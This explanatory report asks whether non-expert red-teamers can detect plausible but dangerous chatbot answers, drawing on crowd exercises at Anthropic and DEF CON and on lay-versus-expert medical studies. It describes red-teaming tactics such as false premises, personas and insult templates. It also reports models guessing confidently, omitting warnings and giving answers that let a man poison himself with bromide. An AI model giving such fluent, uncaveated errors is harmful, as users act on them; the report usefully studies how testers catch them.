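# Can lay red-teamers detect plausible but dangerous answers in medicine, law and chemistry?

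## What does a red-teamer have to do, and where does expertise come in?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail and recording the failures. Companies that build chatbots do it before they release a new model and often continue afterwards. Some testers are security specialists or doctors. Others are crowdworkers, whom a company recruits and pays through an online platform, usually without checking for professional expertise. A lay red-teamer is a tester with no professional training in the field that the chatbot's answer concerns, so a cardiologist who reads a chatbot's advice on tenancy law is a lay tester of that advice.

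A red-teamer tries to provoke a harmful or incorrect reply from a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, before an ordinary or malicious user does. The term "red team" comes from US military exercises in which some forces played the enemy, and the colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how computer security borrowed the term for staged break-ins before AI companies adopted it.

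Nobody has settled exactly what a red-teamer has to do or what expertise the work requires. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this leaves open which flaws count and who should look for them. In the six exercises they examined, the testers were handpicked experts, crowds, or other language models. The crowds had limited time and mostly stayed in areas where a bad answer was easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested.

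### Elicitation and judgement

Gillespie and colleagues describe a red-teamer who takes on a persona, plans and carries out an attack, and then evaluates the model's reply. The steps before the reply are elicitation, which means getting the model to produce a bad answer, and the evaluation is judgement, which means recognising that the answer is bad.

A crowd may be good at provoking harmful answers but poor at judging them. Several hundred people will phrase requests in many different ways and bring tricks and obsessions that no small team would think of, and they don't need a degree to do so. Whether they can judge an answer depends on what it contains. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce a racial slur sees at once that the attack worked, but someone who gets it to recommend a drug dose may not know the correct dose. A specialist could grade the conversations that a crowd collects, but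 Gillespie and colleagues note that untrained crowdworkers did both jobs in Anthropic's 2022 exercise.

Judgement is hardest with a fluent error, which is a mistake in an answer so clear, confident and well organised that its style gives no sign of the problem. Newer models still make such mistakes. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields that include health, law and science. The company calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. A high rate means that a model tends to guess when it does not know.

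In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on factual accuracy. A model can evidently be more accurate than nearly all its rivals and still guess often when it lacks the answer.

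These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, so it gave a wrong answer to about five questions in 100. The questions are also hard by design, since the company drops those that models have mastered. The figures therefore show that confident guessing persists, but they are little help in estimating how often an everyday answer is wrong.

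### What makes an answer hard to check

An answer is expert-domain when a reader cannot tell whether it is correct using only the text and common knowledge. Common knowledge is enough to reject a recipe that calls for baking a loaf for nine hours, but not an answer that gives the dose of a heart drug in milligrams where a doctor would prescribe micrograms, because the sentence reads equally well with either unit.

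A search engine narrows this gap less than one might expect. GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis reports that people with PhDs in the subject answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts who could use the web answered 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. GPQA's questions are designed to resist searching, so the result is a poor guide to how well people handle routine medical queries, but it shows that intelligence and internet access cannot always replace training.

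What a judge needs also varies with the fault. Four kinds matter here:

- An invented fact, such as a legal answer that cites a judgment, complete with parties and year, that no court ever gave.
- A false claim about something real. A chatbot tells a person who has taken too much paracetamol that feeling well the next morning means they are safe, when liver damage can take days to show.
- An omitted warning. An answer recommends ibuprofen to a man who has mentioned that he takes the blood thinner warfarin, and leaves out the risk of bleeding.
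- A true statement applied in the wrong context. A woman in Scotland asks how long she has to sue over a broken contract and gets the six-year limit that applies in England. In Scotland it is generally five.

A patient lay tester has some chance of catching the invented judgment, because there is a name to look up. The omission in the ibuprofen answer is harder to catch because there is nothing to look up. Every sentence may be accurate, and only a reader who already knows what belongs there will notice the gap. Omissions don't reliably disappear as models improve. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts in answers to questions about software code, and its score on that test fell by 14 points.

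### Wrong answers and dangerous correct ones

So far this report has discussed wrong answers that harm the users who trust them. A correct answer can also be dangerous if it helps someone who intends harm. Red-teamers look for both. The personas that Gillespie and colleagues list for testers to play include a terrorist and a well-meaning user in a risky situation, such as a person with a history of an eating disorder who wants dieting advice.

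To judge the dieting advice, a red-teamer has to know what is true and what this user is likely to do with the advice. Judging the terrorist's answer means knowing whether the instructions would work, whether they supply the step that is hard to get right, and how much they add to what anyone can find in a library. A wrong quantity makes medical advice worse, but it may make instructions for a weapon useless. A lay tester who relies on alarming vocabulary will flag the useless instructions and may approve a dull-looking paragraph that solves an attacker's real problem.

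Sometimes a red-teamer cannot judge an answer from its text alone, because the danger depends on who is asking. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. A correct answer about a pathogen may be appropriate for a vetted laboratory but not for a chatbot that anyone can use.

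### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice he found was all about reducing sodium. He decided to eliminate chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

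Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. He recovered over a three-week stay.

The doctors had no record of the conversation, so what the chatbot told him is unknown. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. By their account, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

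Two journalists tried similar questions in August 2025, with different results. The reporter for 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* got a reply that listed sodium bromide as a substitute in salts such as sodium chloride, followed by a question. In the test for Ars Technica's *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, bromide appeared only as a replacement for chlorine-based cleaning or disinfecting agents, with a note about hot tubs. An OpenAI spokesperson referred the reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This makes it plausible that the man received a true chemical statement and applied it to his food, but it doesn't prove that he received dangerous advice.

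A lay red-teamer judging the reply that the doctors obtained would see a tidy answer to a chemistry question. Sodium bromide sounds much like sodium chloride, and the remark about context makes the reply seem careful. A search would quickly turn up warnings that bromide is toxic, but nothing in the reply gives the reader a reason to search.

A chemist would know that bromide and chloride are similar and can replace each other in many salts and reactions, and so would pass the statement as true. They would probably want to know what the substitute was for, and would not put it on food. But they may never have learned what eating bromide for months does to the brain, which is a medical question.

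A doctor who knew that the questioner wanted a salt substitute would start from the patient. Eichenberger and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to such a person, and they presume that a professional would have asked why the person wanted to know. Early in the twentieth century, many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide salts, and bromide poisoning may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. Awareness has faded since US regulators eliminated bromide's use between 1975 and 1989. The man's doctors started from a puzzling blood test, in which the laboratory's method had counted bromide as chloride, and they reached the diagnosis with help from poison-control specialists and a reference work. Plenty of doctors might also approve the chemical statement if they saw it without any mention of a patient.

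The case combines an omitted warning with a true statement in the wrong context. A judge can see the second fault only by knowing the context, and the doctors' test question did not mention food. The case also suggests that expertise helps in drawing out such failures, since a crowdworker told to make a chatbot misbehave is unlikely to think to ask about chloride, whereas a toxicologist might. The man seems to have drawn out the failure by accident, and he did not recognise it.

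### Counting what a tester misses

To measure how often testers overlook dangerous answers, researchers need more than one case. They need a set of answers already classified as dangerous or sound, usually by experts. Suppose experts have graded 100 answers, 20 as dangerous and 80 as sound, and a lay tester then reads all 100 without seeing the grades. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

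| | Tester flags | Tester approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous answers that the tester flags, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous answers that the tester approves, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the tester wrongly flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Some papers call the miss rate a "false positive rate" because they treat approval as the positive result, so it helps to check which mistake a paper is counting.

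Overall accuracy can obscure how many dangerous answers a tester misses. This tester graded 84 of the 100 answers correctly, but a tester who approved everything would score 80 and catch nothing. A high detection rate is not enough by itself either, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every answer. The developer receives from this tester 12 flags, 4 of them mistaken, and 88 approved answers, nearly one in seven of which is dangerous.

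Weak judgement also limits what good elicitation can achieve. If a crowd provokes 90% of the dangerous answers a model can give and detects 40% of those it provokes, it will record 36% of the model's dangerous answers (0.9 × 0.4). Provoking every dangerous answer would raise that figure only to 40% if the detection rate stayed the same.

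## What have large crowds of testers found, and what could they not judge?

Anthropic ran one of the best-documented attempts to test a chatbot with a crowd. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 38,961 attacks. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the exercise still matters because later organisers cited it as a precedent and Ganguli and colleagues wrote openly about what their workers may have been unable to judge.

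Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn the assistant produced two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Conversations usually ended within four turns, and the worker then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective, and left each worker to decide what it meant. By their own ratings, the workers succeeded in about 35% of attacks.

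Around 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so most of the testing came from a small part of the crowd. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working quickly. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for X that starts with the letter Y, and changed only X and Y.

Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent but unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Most adults can recognise a bad answer on any of these topics. Nobody asked the assistant for malicious computer code, although its training data had included code. Ganguli and colleagues thought testers might have tried this if more of them had been domain experts.

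### How far the raters agreed

Because a self-rating depends on who gives it, three reviewers also rated the success of each attack in the sample. Ganguli and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by luck:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of rater pairs that give an attack the same grade, averaged over all attacks. C is the share of pairs that would match if raters assigned grades at random, using each grade as often as it occurs in the whole set. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

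Fleiss's kappa for the original worker and the three reviewers together was 0.32 on the full five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues binarised the ratings, counting a 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure. Among the reviewers alone, the binarised figure was 0.55. Some of the rise from 0.32 is probably arithmetical. The standard form of kappa treats a 3 against a 4 the same as a 0 against a 4, and binarising removes many of these small disagreements.

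If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two raters grading at random in that proportion would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that two actual raters agree about 77% of the time and disagree on nearly one attack in four. Ganguli and colleagues called the agreement poor to fair.

Kappa measures how much raters agree, and they can agree and still be wrong. If the worker and all three reviewers approve an answer with a tenfold error in a drug dose, they agree perfectly. A higher kappa would therefore not have proved that the crowd could catch fluent errors. The low kappa is also weak evidence about such errors, because most of the conversations concerned offensive or unethical content, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

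### Answers the workers may have been unable to grade

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that some workers made attacks that "required domain expertise to evaluate", such as asking for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. The researchers did not know whether those workers had that expertise. They also asked workers to rate how actionable the replies were, which is the crucial question about a bomb recipe, but they saw no clear signal in the ratings and did not report them.

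The researchers themselves had a similar difficulty. In 916 attacks, workers had tried to extract personal information. Some of the addresses that the assistant supplied appeared to be made up, but the social security numbers were hard to check, so the researchers filtered them out of the public dataset as a precaution.

Ganguli and colleagues proposed asking outside organisations that specialise in a field to red-team the model, or letting crowdworkers flag attacks that need expertise to evaluate. Specialists are equipped to judge the answers, but flagging would cost less and should work for a bomb recipe, since anyone can see that it involves chemistry. Flagging would do little for a reply like the one about bromide and chloride, which gives a lay reader no reason to ask for help.

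### How a worker's mistake could reach the model

Anthropic also used the workers' choices between pairs of replies to train a separate "preference model", which predicts how harmless workers would find a reply. One version of the assistant drafted 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the preference model scored best. Anthropic trained another version with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant adjusting the assistant until its replies scored well.

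Workers' errors of judgement could reach the assistant by the same route. If a worker marks a lurid but useless poison recipe as more harmful than a dull one that works, the preference model trains on an example that labels the dangerous reply as safer. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but an error that most workers share does not, and RLHF then rewards the assistant for replies people approve of, whether or not their judgement is right.

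The preference model's scores also served as a second measure of the attacks' success. By that measure, the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they grew larger. This result depends on the crowd's judgement both in training the assistants and in scoring them, so it could not reveal kinds of harm the workers could not recognise.

### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, AI Village held a public red-teaming contest at a convention centre in Las Vegas with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. AI Village runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker convention. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. They held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. Judges accepted 2,702, or about 42%.

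Contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range or excuse forced child labour. Five tasks, including the one on legal misinformation, came with the condition that the information "must be verifiable via Wikipedia". No task mentioned medicine or chemistry. One asked contestants to make a model claim a qualification, such as being a licensed therapist, but a judge can tell that the claim is false without knowing anything about therapy. The Wikipedia rule made quick grading possible, but it excluded errors that only a specialist would notice.

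Contestants mostly chose subjects other than law. The tasks on legal misinformation and citizens' rights together accounted for 4% of conversations, while the credit card task accounted for 13%.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates from the organisers' final report. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. Contestants chose what to submit, so these figures don't show how often the models made these mistakes in ordinary use.

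The most reliable tactic was to start from a false premise. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the model replied with details of the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore". CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes another contestant who posed as a historian and got a model to agree that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence".

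These testers knew the answers were false because they had supplied the falsehood. The contest barely tested the different skill of spotting an error that a model introduces unprompted. A participant named Jane got a model to invent a law on child pornography that she called convincing on its face. She had set out to obtain a fake law, and she worked for a non-profit concerned with child exploitation. Someone asking the same model an honest question would have neither advantage in recognizing the law as fake.

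### Who decided what counted

Seven judges scored the submissions, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times. That is more than 900 submissions per judge, even if only one judge read each submission. The judges sometimes disagreed. CyberScoop reports that one task was to get a model to say that some people are worth less than others, and that a contestant got it to rank doctors above other professions. Some judges thought the model had only described the profession's value to society, but Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser who also judged, thought it had ranked people.

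Graders could also lack the knowledge to judge a submission. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the group's founder recalls a rehearsal at Howard University where he could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could sort the submissions, but final grades needed more than one person.

Later contests changed the rules. The rules in *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, published by GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, assign three judges to each submission at random and require two of them to approve it. A vote settles disputes like the one about doctors, but it can't supply knowledge that all three judges lack. The 2024 DEF CON contest asked for flaws that the model's own documentation had missed, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by CSET, a Georgetown University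 research centre.

### What the instructions leave out

What testers find also depends on what they are told to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named one field, such as medicine.

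To measure the effect, they ran a simulation without human testers. They took five sets of instructions written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, the body and the mind) at three levels of detail. A language model then followed each of the 45 versions, wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the replies, 20,812 of which were usable.

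| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With or without examples of harm | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. The instructions can therefore affect the result almost as much as the choice of model.

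More specific instructions did not always make attacks more successful. Against one heavily guarded target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions were about physical harm in general, but 5.3% succeeded when the instructions were to get steps for making the poison ricin. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across the five targets.

The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the rest. Each of the five original texts either had them or did not, so other differences between the texts may explain the gap. The results also come from a model following instructions, and people may respond differently. Still, Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" also holds for human crowds.

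Testers given open instructions do not necessarily cover everything. The crowds in the Anthropic and DEF CON red-teaming exercises rarely tested for bad advice, which is how a fluent error does harm. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted conversations from both exercises by topic, along with conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the users' flagged conversations, but less than 1% of the conversations from either exercise. Weidinger and colleagues caution that differences in style may have affected the sorting, but the gap is very large.

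### What crowds can see and professionals may miss

Companies still have good reasons to use crowds. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company cannot red-team at scale internally and needs people with different backgrounds to try things from different angles. Crowds also resemble the public that will use the product. The summary of the DEF CON report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) warns that ordinary people may accidentally mislead a model by mentioning their preferences or sounding sure of themselves. Specialists who think like attackers may overlook this. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a practitioner who told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

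Some harms are visible only to people with a particular language or background. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) says Singapore's government organised a contest in 2024 because most red teaming focused on the West. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Few companies could find that range of knowledge among their own staff.

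Weidinger and colleagues measured how much such knowledge changes a judgement. They collected 8,360 conversations in which testers tried to make a model break a safety rule. In some, the testers had to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by gender, race or both. Members of the targeted group judged that the model broke the rule in 50% of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

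Members of the group objected more often than outsiders did to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more willing to accept a conversation because the model had refused or added a disclaimer. A lay reader might similarly trust medical advice because it ends with a suggestion to consult a doctor.

In this study, testers' group membership affected their judgement but made no significant difference to how well they attacked the model. The higher rate of flags does not by itself prove better judgement, because there is no answer key for hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets have the best claim to judge it.

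For the rules that involved medical expertise, only medical professionals rated the conversations, so the study cannot show what lay judges would have missed.

Drawing on testers' experience of prejudice can also hurt them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recommends long-term care and peer support for these testers, because distress may emerge only after the sessions end.

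In a workshop at Microsoft Research, described in *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026), 11 Jewish, Muslim and Christian leaders tested ChatGPT with 738 prompts. Technology companies rarely recruit people with this kind of expertise. One leader caught an answer claiming that Christianity had "redefined oneness", and pointed out that oneness is the name of a doctrine that Christianity treats as heresy. Another wrote of a reply, "The information appears to be accurate. However, the sources are not credible." Most readers would have had no reason to doubt either answer. The leaders were lay people in computer security, but they saw the faults because they were experts in the subject of the answers.

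Lutz and Weyl then ran 671 related prompts through an older OpenAI model and had Microsoft's standard content filter score the replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter gave 13% of them a score above zero. Nobody established how many of the replies were harmful, so this figure is not a detection rate. Worryingly, the filter flagged nothing when a user planned to max out credit cards to prepare for the rapture, or when another claimed to hear the voice of Jesus and dismissed suggestions of mental illness.

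## In medicine, what do clinicians catch that lay readers miss?

*MEDHALU*, a 2026 conference paper by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, compares lay and professional judges, which Weidinger and colleagues' study did not do. Its 30 lay judges and 30 judges with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine received the same 500 answers. All were native English speakers living in the UK.

The answers were to questions from three existing collections. HealthQA contains short questions written by medical experts, such as what the symptoms of tonsillitis are. LiveQA contains longer questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, including one from an airport worker who asked when they could return to work without exposing people to shingles. MedicationQA contains questions from the public about drugs.

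Agarwal and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write answers that sounded plausible but contained a fault. Some answers contradicted established facts, some did not address the question, and some contradicted themselves. One gave cold air as the main cause of pneumonia and dairy products as a possible contributor. Each participant had two hours to judge 50 answers, and three people from each group read each answer.

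### How large was the gap?

The main score in the study is macro-F1, which builds on two simpler measures. For faulty answers, recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for sound answers, using approvals instead of flags, gives a second F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so faulty and sound answers count equally even if there are more of one than the other. A perfect judge scores 1. Laypeople scored 0.57 overall and the experts scored 0.70.

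About 74% of the full set of 2,077 answers were faulty, so a judge who flagged every answer as faulty would be right about 74% of the time. That accuracy is higher than the laypeople's on all three collections and the experts' on two. But the judge's macro-F1 would be only 0.43, because the F1 for sound answers would be zero.

Agarwal and colleagues do not report detection rates, but their other figures imply them. Let p be the share of answers that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

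accuracy = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

average recall = (d + 1 − f) / 2

Laypeople's accuracy on HealthQA was 0.67, and their average recall was 0.75. If 75% of the answers in the judged sample were faulty, as in the full collection, laypeople caught about 59% of the faulty answers (d) and wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound ones (f). The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are rough.

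| Collection | Group | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Detection rate (estimate) | False-alarm rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | Laypeople | 0.65 | 67% | 59% | 9% |
| HealthQA | Experts | 0.79 | 81% | 78% | 10% |
| LiveQA | Laypeople | 0.47 | 51% | 47% | 39% |
| LiveQA | Experts | 0.57 | 59% | 60% | 44% |
| MedicationQA | Laypeople | 0.57 | 58% | 55% | 33% |
| MedicationQA | Experts | 0.71 | 73% | 73% | 27% |

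On these estimates, laypeople missed between 41% and 53% of the faults, and experts missed between 22% and 40%. On HealthQA, the two groups raised false alarms about equally often, so the laypeople's lower score came almost entirely from missed faults. On LiveQA, laypeople flagged sound answers nearly as often as faulty ones. Experts also struggled with LiveQA, perhaps because its questions are long and personal, and a judge has to work out what applies to the person asking. LiveQA is also the smallest collection and probably supplied only about 60 of the 500 answers.

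### How far to trust the comparison

The answer key is weaker than it looks, because it records what GPT-3.5 was told to do. In one of the paper's examples of a faulty answer, the question is about hydrogen peroxide drops in a broken ear drum, and the reply is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." That answer is poor but unlikely to hurt anyone, yet an expert who approved it would be marked wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' judgements and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with expert accuracy of 59% to 81%. Even the HealthQA result would give a kappa nearer 0.6.

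Other features of the study could have made the gap look smaller or larger than it is in practice. Nearly a third of the planted faults were self-contradictions, which an attentive reader can notice without knowing any medicine. The researchers broke down results by type of fault only for the language models they tested as detectors, so we can't tell whether laypeople did better on these. The study also accepted a degree in health as enough to make someone an "expert", even though that person may never have treated a patient. More experienced clinicians might have caught more.

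The experts said they relied on their own knowledge and on trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Part of their advantage may therefore come from knowing what to look up.

Everyone in the study was also looking for faults in a mostly faulty set. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has no such warning, and neither does a red-teamer whose model is usually right.

### Answers that doctors doubted and readers approved

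In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, later published in NEJM AI), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested readers without telling them to look for errors. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians then marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. The researchers classed an answer as low accuracy if most of the four marked it maybe accurate or inaccurate, and 44% of the answers fell into this group.

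Three hundred members of the public took part in three experiments. In the most relevant one, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. Some came from HealthTap's doctors, some were high-accuracy AI answers and some were low-accuracy AI answers.

| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
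| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

If the physicians' grades were right, these readers detected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, with no statistically significant differences between the two.

In one question from the study, a person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor on HealthTap said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrongly replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, and a lay reader could easily mistake that caution for expertise.

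The 13% figure probably understates lay readers' ability. "Low accuracy" included answers that the physicians merely doubted, and the physicians knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who did know the source rated the AI answers much lower. Some of the answers that lay readers approved may therefore have been acceptable.

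The doctors' answers were also an easy standard to match. Several printed in the paper are hurried and full of typing errors, and readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI answers. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score, but none of those measures would detect misspellings or muddled explanations.

In another of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. We can infer little about red teaming from this result, because recognising the author is a different task from recognising an error. A reader may spot a chatbot's style and still believe a wrong dose, or reject the dose without knowing who wrote it.

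### Errors that lay readers did reject

Lay readers did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short chatbot replies about common health problems. Five of the replies were inaccurate. Participants said how much they agreed that each reply was accurate.

| Inaccurate advice about | Rejected it | Neutral | Accepted it |
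|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| A child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| A rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| A headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

On average, participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate replies and 14% of the accurate ones. The 58% detection rate is more than four times the rate in Shekar and colleagues' study.

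The difference is probably due partly to the content of the errors. The chatbot told the user to ignore heartburn because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and most adults distrust a claim that sweeping. More than a third of the participants accepted the headache reply, which attributed the symptoms to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. That advice sounds sensible unless the reader knows that a headache with disturbed vision can be serious.

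Participants also had help that a red-teamer would lack. They saw three replies about each health problem in a fixed order, with the inaccurate one second, so they had just read accurate advice on the same problem. In the chest-pain case, they first read a warning of a possible heart attack and advice to call emergency services, and 27% still accepted the inaccurate reply that followed.

The response options also differed. Unsure readers could choose a neutral option here, whereas Shekar and colleagues' readers had to call each answer valid or not. Some of the latter may have approved low-accuracy answers only because they had no strong reason to object.

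The good result also calls for caution. The researchers judged which replies were inaccurate without a clinician's check, and may have chosen errors that are fairly obvious to non-doctors. They also did not record participants' education or occupation, so some of the "lay" readers could have been nurses.

The wording of the replies seemed to have little effect on participants. They rated a tentatively worded chest-pain reply 5.4 out of 7 for sounding confident and a confidently worded one 5.2. Disclaimers had no consistent effect. Depending on the reply, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and about 41% to 88% when there wasn't. These are only loose patterns, because the wording of the disclaimers varied and the researchers did not test each feature separately.

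Together, the two studies suggest that lay readers can catch medical errors that clash with familiar health advice, but do badly when the answer sounds reasonable and the relevant fact is less well known.

### When people hold the conversation themselves

Patients who use a chatbot have to decide what to tell it as well as judge its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

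Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time.

People using the same models did far worse. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their responses and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

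The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In roughly half of the conversations where the model did mention a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one.

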